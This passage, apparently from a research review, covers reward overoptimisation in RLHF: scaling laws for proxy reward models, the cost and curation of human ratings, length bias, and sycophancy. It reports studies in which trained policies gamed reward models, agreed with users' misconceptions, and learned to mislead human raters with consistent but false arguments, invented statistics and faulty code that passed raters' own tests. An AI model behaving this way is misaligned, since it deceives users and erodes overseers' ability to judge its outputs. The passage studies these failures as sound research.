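Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, as the reward model grew, the coefficient a hardly changed, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Small changes in b have large effects. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

The team compared only two sizes of policy, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This differs from Pan and colleagues' simulations, in which larger policies hacked the reward more, but two sizes are too few to settle whether policy size matters.

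More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave a substantially higher score. At the value *JudgmentBench* put on its lawyers' time, a developer would spend about $32,000 on comparisons before the reward model did much better than chance. The coefficients a and b varied less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model.

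The drift penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty, and the proxy score was higher. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues found a compatible result in smaller open models. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of λ = 0.2 to prevent the fall in gold score, and the policy ended up noticeably worse than it could have been.

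#### Several rounds of fresh ratings

The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what repeated collection of ratings would achieve. Suppose a developer divides training into k rounds, trains a new reward model for each, and covers a distance of d/k in every round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

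The k rounds therefore add b·d·log k to the gain from a single long run. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four or from four to eight, so if each round needs its own full set of ratings, each further improvement of the same size costs twice as much as the last. The OpenAI team derived this formula but did not test it, and expected it to fail for very short rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining reward models on updated feedback slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains over successive rounds.

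### What a gold reward model leaves out

The gold model is itself a learned model. The proxy's top-scoring answer to the riddle, out of 30,000 samples, was a description of potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it had given the sponge, so it counts as an improvement in the experiment. InstructGPT's reward models also mispredicted more than a quarter of raters' choices, so the "true" reward in these experiments differs somewhat from what the raters wanted. The team's main stated limitation is that the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels but not how far the labels depart from what people intend, while real RLHF has both problems.

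Flaws that the gold model shares with its proxies are harder to detect. The models all came from the GPT-3 family. If they all overrated long or confident answers, a policy that exploited this would raise both the gold and proxy scores, and would appear to have improved.

Gold labels are also more consistent than human ones. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of their labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters, and found that optimising against a single reward model still led to overoptimisation. But random reversals average out as data accumulates, so they don't imitate errors that most raters share. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on both kinds of feedback. In most games, agents trained on human contractors' comparisons did about as well as those trained on the program's comparisons. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the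 contractors had tried to encourage promising behaviour and produced a misaligned reward.

All this suggests that the design understates reward hacking. Many of the proxies were tiny, though, which has the opposite effect. A developer would be unlikely to use a 12-million-parameter reward model to train a policy a hundred times its size.

### Falls and plateaus in larger models

Experiments since 2025 have used much larger models. They often find the same fall, but sometimes only a plateau.

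In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the gold score rose slowly and then declined under PPO against a standard reward model. Under best-of-n, the gold score fell as divergence grew with one reward model, and rose slowly before levelling off with another. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports PPO runs in which the scores from a separate oracle model began to decline early. *APLOT* (2025) used a gold model with 27 billion parameters and proxies with 8 billion. With several of the proxies, the gold score levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches with 19 samples, but with the paper's own reward model it kept rising throughout the tested range. Each of these papers proposes a new reward model, so its authors had reason to choose settings in which the standard ones do badly. The papers show that the decline still happens with larger models, but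 they are weak evidence about how often.

The same curve appeared in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which rewarded a policy according to written grading criteria rather than a reward model trained on ratings. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4% over the same late steps.

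*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2022 experiment. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. Their main result is a joint law for the amounts of data and optimisation. They describe either a plateau or a decline beyond the best amount of optimisation.

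The formula for best-of-n can account for both. If a = 1 and b = 0.15, the peak is at 11 nats, or about 180,000 samples. The gain is 1.54 at 1,000 samples and 1.63 at 8,192, against a maximum of 1.67. An experiment that stopped at 8,192 samples would show the gain flattening but not falling. A plateau therefore doesn't show that further optimisation would be safe, because the decline may lie beyond the tested range. This is more likely when the reward model is good.

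#### Policies trained on language-model judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing, using language models as judges that pick the better of two stories. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on 21,000 pairs of stories, labelled the training data for smaller judges. Some of these gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. Policies with up to 8 billion parameters were then trained directly on the smaller judges' choices between pairs of stories the policies had just written.

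Policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training with bare-verdict judges, and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one about 59% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second. These averages exaggerate the fall somewhat. The peak is the highest of about 47 noisy measurements, so even a run that had only levelled off would show a loss. Two of the six best combinations of judge and policy had their highest rating at the last step measured, but others clearly declined. The rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size fell from 803 to 501.

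The reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's choices more accurately on a fixed set of stories, but the policy trained with the bare-verdict judge reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched pairs. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. A developer who selects a reward model by its test-set accuracy may therefore pay for accuracy that does not hold once a policy is optimised against the model.

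Bare verdicts may have an advantage partly because the gold judge also gives bare verdicts. When Raychev and colleagues showed 80 pairs of stories to a different, larger judge, it preferred the bare-verdict policy's story 42 times, close to chance. In one setting with a high gold rating, 94% of the bare-verdict policy's stories opened with the same line.

Larger policies peaked sooner when they trained on a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. The OpenAI team measured where the peak fell by divergence rather than by training step, and a larger policy may move further in each step, so this result doesn't directly contradict the team's finding about policy size.

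Weakening the drift penalty generally helped in Raychev and colleagues' tests with a judge that gave only a verdict. The highest gold rating rose from 357 at the strongest setting, 0.1, to 1,122 at the weakest, 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Even at the weakest setting, the policy was less than one nat from its reference by the paper's rough estimate. Choosing the strongest penalty as a precaution would have lowered the highest gold rating by 765 points.

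## Experiments on how many ratings a reward model needs

Ratings cost money and too much optimisation risks reward hacking, so developers need to know how much optimisation a given number of ratings can support. The OpenAI team found that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but found no simple rule linking the score's peak to the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose such a rule and test it.

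### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Their theory replaces the language model with a much simpler selection problem. There is a huge stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The developer has M comparisons, and a policy that may move at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

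σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Ignoring constants, this ceiling is proportional to √min(log M, K), so either the ratings (log M) or the permitted drift (K) limits the gain, whichever term is smaller.

Choosing a good response is like picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution with limited information about which one is best. The growth is slow because even the true best draw improves slowly as the number of draws increases. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only 4.9 above it.

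The proof derives the two limits separately. For drift, the chosen response's reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, so K nats of KL divergence can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The earlier formula for normally distributed scores gives the same limit when the reward model is perfect.

The proof derives the limit from data by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the ratings contain no information about any others, so choosing an unrated response gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the rated responses are relevant to a typical prompt. Even a developer who knew their exact rewards could only pick the best one, and the average maximum of that many normal draws gives the logarithmic term. Under the proof's assumptions, no reward model or training method can avoid this limit.

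With M comparisons, a developer can get close to the ceiling by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses. For 300,000 comparisons, this fully ranks about 775 responses, and the policy chooses the highest-ranked relevant one. Because taking a square root halves the logarithm, the gain is about 1/√2 of the ceiling when both budgets are large.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the same law holds when raters choose noisily according to the Bradley-Terry model, because a response's share of wins shows its rank once it has been compared with enough others. But the guarantee is very weak for datasets of realistic size. With 300,000 comparisons and noise on the same scale as the spread in quality, the proof's upper bound on the reward lost to noise is more than 30,000 standard deviations. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the law describes noisy ratings in practice.

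#### What more ratings would buy

If the ceiling grows exactly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%. Raising it another 41% would require squaring the number to 90 billion comparisons, which would cost about $60 billion at 67 cents each. Doubling a set of 50,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 3% and would cost $790,000 at the value *JudgmentBench* put on its lawyers' time.

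These percentages assume that every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If only 1% of the rated responses are relevant to a typical prompt, the full formula gives an increase of 84% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, because 600 comparisons support so little optimisation. Nobody knows the relevant fraction, p, for a real reward model, so the theory predicts the shape of the curve better than its height.

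Based on the theory, Aouad and colleagues also recommend increasing the drift K in step with log(pM). Ten times as many ratings justify about 2.3 more nats of drift, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples. Drifting further can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

### The test with simulated raters

Aouad and colleagues used a policy with 4 billion parameters to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat-comparison site. They split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs and used the 70-billion-parameter gold model to label the better response in each pair. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 other prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimisation.

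They then fitted a straight line to the peak gains, using √(log M) as the horizontal axis. It explained between 95% and 99% of the variance across ten combinations of proxy size, noise and optimisation method. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Assumed growth of the peak gain | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
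| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weak evidence that the ceiling grows with the square root of log M. Log M itself fitted slightly better in both noisy settings with the smallest proxy. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range, and each fit has two free parameters and uses only ten proxies. The difference matters for extrapolation because a ceiling proportional to log M would rise by 97%, rather than 40%, with 500 times the data.

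The larger sets also had more prompts and more training updates, not just more ratings. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. InstructGPT's raters ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts. A developer who spread 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might get a better reward model than the experiment got from its smallest set. Each proxy made one pass through its data in batches of 600, so the smallest set provided one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement may come from longer training.

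Whether the gold rewards are normally distributed appears to matter less. They were skewed towards low values on all four prompts the team examined, yet the predicted curve still fitted.

The result is also limited in how far it applies to RLHF because the raters were simulated, the team didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, and both the theory and the experiment fix the comparisons in advance. Instead of reinforcement learning, the team used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimal policy under a drift penalty. A developer like Meta, which collected new ratings of each improved chat model, can direct later ratings towards responses that the earlier ones made likely. The ceiling doesn't apply to ratings collected this way. The recorded peak is also optimistic, because finding it requires the gold reward, which a real developer doesn't have.

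### Mistakes and real differences between raters

Real ratings are noisy. Two InstructGPT raters agreed about 73% of the time, and any two of Lyu and colleagues' physicians agreed about 70% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the company Skywork AI to clean up public comparison data. Trained annotators who were not experts in the subjects they judged, and who worked without language-model tools, matched the project's human-verified labels on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones.

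If all disagreement came from independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each rater chose wrongly 16% of the time. A comparison with that error rate provides at most 0.36 bits of information, while an error-free one can provide 1 bit. A majority vote among three raters would reduce the error rate to 7%, at three times the cost. The developer could instead buy three times as many distinct comparisons and let the mistakes average out during training.

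The simulated raters in Aouad and colleagues' noise test were worse than this, with about a third of their choices differing from the gold model's. Two such raters would agree only 55% to 66% of the time. The peak gain still grew with more data, so independent mistakes seem to make ratings less efficient but not useless.

Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference rather than mistakes, though. Suppose that 60% of raters strongly prefer a brief answer and 40% strongly prefer a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the brief answer a lead of 0.41 points, the same lead as if every rater were nearly indifferent. More ratings from the same population make this estimate more precise, but they don't show whether the raters are divided or nearly indifferent. At InstructGPT's setting of λ = 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the brief answer's odds against the detailed one by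 more than 600 million, so practically everyone gets the brief answer.

The Skywork annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better. This makes the labels more consistent but removes some real differences of judgement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not capture minority preferences. In early trials, they found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial features such as text format, an observation they describe as under-studied.

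### Why a plain estimate can fail with any number of ratings

Even if raters' mistakes are independent, many ratings don't guarantee a good policy. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study a reward model in which only the last layer learns. The rest of the network turns each output into d fixed numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. They assume that the true reward is also a weighted sum of these features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

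With the usual training method and n comparisons, the error in the d learned weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), ignoring a term for the desired confidence. But this measure of error reflects only the ways in which the compared outputs differed, so it can be tiny even when the score of a rarely compared output is badly wrong.

Zhu and colleagues prove that in some cases, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring output falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 points on average, for every n above one. A simple example, not theirs, shows how this can happen. Output A is one point better than B, and C is one point worse. Raters compare A with B thousands of times but C with B only once. Under Bradley-Terry, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the most probable score for C is as high as the method allows, so the policy always picks C and falls two points short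 of A. The expected loss is 0.54 points however many times raters compare A with B.

A cautious estimate avoids this by marking down outputs that the ratings cover poorly. In the example, one win isn't enough to lift C above A, so the policy writes A. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy based on such an estimate falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to √(d/n), provided that the ratings cover the good outputs well enough. This condition is essential because the cautious policy would avoid C even if C were the best output, and the developer would need more ratings of C to find out.

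They suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for drift is one way to introduce this caution. The penalty helps only if raters have judged plenty of the outputs that the reference policy often produces, which is another argument for on-policy ratings. It also doesn't distinguish an output well covered by ratings from a poorly covered one when the reference policy produces both equally often.

Another of their results compares two ways of training a reward model on rankings. The InstructGPT team split each ranking into pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. The alternative models the whole ranking as a sequence of choices, in which the rater picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. Both methods converge on the right weights, but with a lot of data the second has a smaller error, so it needs fewer rankings for the same accuracy.

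#### Two theories with different rates

The rate √(d/n) is much more encouraging than Aouad and colleagues' ceiling because the two theories rest on opposite assumptions about generalisation. Zhu and colleagues assume that every rating helps to estimate the same d feature weights, which improves the score of every output that shares those features. The developer has to search among responses in Aouad and colleagues' model because each response's reward is independent of all the others.

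Real reward models lie somewhere in between. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. If the rate applied literally, GPT-3 would need three times as many ratings. But in the OpenAI team's experiments, larger reward models did better with the same data, presumably because their features were more useful. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to how many ratings a developer should buy.

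### Twelve million comparisons that added almost nothing

Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts, the responses or both in over 99% of them. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small seed set did not produce a better reward model than the seed set alone. In another experiment, a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9 on benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for a model trained on the best single dataset.

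Diminishing returns alone would explain a small gain, because if the ceiling grows as √(log M), raising M from one million to 13 million comparisons lifts it by only 9%. But curated comparisons from the same sources kept improving the reward model, so the quality of the labels must also have mattered.

In the first of two curation stages, people verified labels according to a written protocol, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human-verified ones as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong and looked for more pairs like them. In the second stage, the team kept or relabelled millions of pairs without new human work, according to whether their labels matched the judgments of first-stage reward models and language-model judges.

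The table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage. "Corrected" means that the team also added the rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed.

| Training data | Seed | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
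| Filtered with human guidance and corrected | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The annotation method also made a large difference. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the seed model's score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had a description of what a good response to each prompt should contain, and to 3.2 points under the full protocol, which let them check facts and code with search engines and language models. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend more on each rating than to buy more ratings.

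Labeling each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that pace, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for $8,000 to $80,000, excluding the researchers' unpaid work and the cost of running the language models. The cost is low, but nine months is a long time for a developer whose policy changes every few weeks.

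About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture, were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on benchmark accuracy. But Raychev and colleagues' experiments showed that accuracy can be a poor guide to how a reward model behaves under optimisation. In more direct tests, reinforcement learning with the new reward model raised a Llama policy's average score on four chat benchmarks to 40.9, compared with 34.4 using the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter one. With best-of-n, performance on tasks with known answers generally kept rising as n grew. But the best-of-n tests used at most 32 responses per prompt, or 2.5 nats, and many reward models remain reliable at that distance, so the tests don't show how much more optimisation the curated data would support.

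### Sending people only the hard comparisons

Curation still needs people to check many pairs. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) claims that a developer can match a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human labels by carefully choosing which pairs people label.

GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on its labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair that GPT-4o labelled correctly. Weak agreement or disagreement suggests a hard pair or a wrong label, and people relabel a batch of these. Where the disagreement is strongest, the method reverses the label without human review. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs whose labels look reliable, and the process repeats.

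Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, one with 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and the other with 93,000 comparisons of summaries. They worked with a random quarter of each, then used the final reward model to label the rest. With human labels for 6% of the full chatbot dataset, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the summary dataset, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. According to a language-model judge, policies trained on the resulting labels beat a supervised baseline 58.1% of the time on the chatbot data and 62.3% on the summaries, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for policies trained on all the human labels.

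These results don't establish that 6% to 7% of real human labels would be enough. No one rated anything new for the study. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, after Xu and colleagues had trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. The altered labels then served as the correct answers for every experiment, so the reference standard depended on the complete set of human ratings and was unusually easy for a reward model to predict. An accuracy of nearly 90% is well above the rate at which real raters usually agree with each other.

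Xu and colleagues defend the reversals as correcting known errors in the datasets. On the chatbot data, policies trained on the altered labels beat the supervised baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for policies trained on the original labels. On the summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. These results suggest that many of the labels they reversed were mistakes, though some were probably real differences of judgement.

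The alteration also favours the method. RLTHF sends people the pairs that are hardest to judge, where real raters would disagree most, and gives each of their answers four times the weight. In the experiment, those answers were correct by definition. With real raters, a developer might need several people per pair, each spending longer than usual. At 67 cents a label, labelling 6% of the chatbot dataset would cost about $6,500, compared with $108,000 for all of it. Using five raters per pair would raise that to about $32,000, still a large saving if the method works as well with real ratings.

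## Reward hacking seen in human studies and deployed systems

In experiments with gold reward models, the labels are correct by definition, but human ratings can be wrong. A policy trained on human ratings can therefore get high scores for bad outputs in two ways. The reward model may predict the ratings badly and give high scores to outputs the raters would reject. Or it may predict the ratings accurately when the raters are mistaken, as they were about the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

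A developer can often tell whether the problem lies in the reward model or the ratings by showing the optimised outputs to raters. If the reward model's scores have risen but raters like the outputs less than before, the model predicts the raters' judgments poorly, and fresh ratings of those outputs can correct it. If raters like the outputs more but an independent check finds no improvement, the problem lies in the ratings, and more ratings of the same kind won't help.

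### Summaries that scored higher and got worse

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters hired through Upwork and two labelling companies chose the better of two summaries of the same post. To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, the team used an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and trained several policies against it with drift penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written themselves.

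Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, raters' approval fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually raters preferred the summaries it scored lower. The team published samples from a policy that had drifted 250 nats from its starting point, describing them as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. The policies behind the paper's main results had drifted 14 and 18 nats.

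Later experiments found the same rise and fall with gold models as the judges instead of people. The people who rejected the summaries here belonged to the same workforce whose choices had trained the reward model, so the fault was that the model fit their preferences poorly. This is a single curve from one task and a small reward model, so it is weak evidence of where the peak lies for current systems.

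The team also found specific reward-model errors that a policy could exploit. It added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter one did so only about a quarter of the time, but it was biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6% (66.0% in an appendix). When the improvement made the summary longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time.

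### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured what such a bias does during training. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three public datasets. In the first, people compared long answers to general questions. In the second, upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange decided which of two technical answers counted as better. In the third, a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies in a conversation.

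Researchers sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band before and after training. A gain within a band can't come from length, so the rest of the total gain must come from a shift to longer outputs.

| Source of the comparisons | Average length before and after (tokens) | Share of score gain not due to length | How often the longer output was the preferred one | Correlation between score and length |
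|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| Synthetic | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The 2.0% is a rough estimate because few outputs from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the outputs shorter, the share was 15.1%. In both cases, the policy trained on human ratings raised its score mostly by writing more.

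The raters had only a mild preference for longer answers, but the reward model greatly exaggerated it. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models were not confident about most comparisons, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. When they balanced the human ratings by length and trained a new reward model, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The reward model had apparently learned little from these ratings besides length. The problem therefore came mainly from how the model fit the data, although the data did contain a real preference for longer answers.

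The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs for approaching a target length. Policies trained on the formula beat the starting policy 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. With learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may also favour long answers. But length alone didn't determine their choices. On the general questions, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy gave longer answers than training on the formula did, but won only 48% of the time.

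These policies were small and trained on public data, and better ratings seem to help. Stiennon and colleagues chose posts whose original summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, partly to limit the influence of length. Their policy still learned to write longer summaries. They estimated that length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a supervised model of the same size. After they adjusted for length, raters still preferred its summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

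### Ratings that favour agreement

A reward model that fits its raters better will also learn their weaknesses, such as a preference for responses that agree with the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as praising a poem more warmly because the user wrote it, or dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found such behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. When a user asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

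To see whether ratings encourage this, the team examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from GPT-4's assessments. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Raters were more likely to choose responses that agreed with the user, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. They were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

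No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Even a small preference can matter a great deal if a model can easily satisfy it on every prompt. The preference for longer answers in Singhal and colleagues' human ratings was also about six points, yet length came to account for nearly all of the gain in score. Agreeing with the user is probably about as easy as writing more, so a small preference for agreement could have a similarly large effect.

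Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly, using 266 misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One response agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, which should have made them harder to fool. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

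The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no reasons and the sycophantic responses were the best of 4,096 attempts.

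The team points out that if people had reliably preferred the truth, Anthropic could have improved the reward model simply by collecting more ratings. People didn't, so the ratings were partly at fault. The fault can't all be traced to human raters, though, because the reward model had also learned from an AI system's judgements of harmlessness.

#### Whether optimisation makes it worse

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the response it scored highest, out of up to 32, made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy became more likely to repeat mistakes and to bias its feedback towards what the user wanted to hear. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

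The clearest sign of harm comes from a test in which researchers prompted a policy to be sycophantic and, for each of the hardest misconceptions, kept the response that the reward model scored highest out of 4,096. That response was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% if an ideal judge that always preferred the truth had chosen it. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the policy had produced a truthful response, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

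More recent measurements also suggest that training after pretraining contributes to sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Giving up an answer when the user objected was largely absent before fine-tuning and present in every version after it. But fine-tuning includes imitating written responses as well as training on preferences, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

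These studies may also label some responses sycophantic that users would see as ordinary politeness. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found that it doesn't evaluate how people perceive the responses. That doubt applies less to the misconceptions, where one response was false.

### Raters who became easier to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured human approval and correctness before and after reinforcement learning. They tested policies with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem. The program counted as correct if it passed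 all of the dataset's tests for that problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

For the questions, the team trained one policy against a general reward model, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. It trained another against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task. The programming task had no learned reward model. People in a pilot study had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the policy received a reward whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

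Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 problems per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
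|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time.

Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. It came from changes in the outputs. The untrained policy often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, whereas the trained one argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained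 policy's faulty programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the rater's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward and had people judge outputs for 160 of the problems. Correctness improved, and raters accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. The effect is therefore explained by the imperfect rewards rather than by reinforcement learning itself.

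#### What an unhurried rating would cost

Because approval rose, the reward models' mispredictions of people can't be the only problem. The problem lay at least partly in what convinces people. The two causes are hard to separate completely because the people who judged the results weren't the people whose ratings had trained the reward models. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit, so hurried ratings can't explain that case, though mispredictions may have contributed to it.

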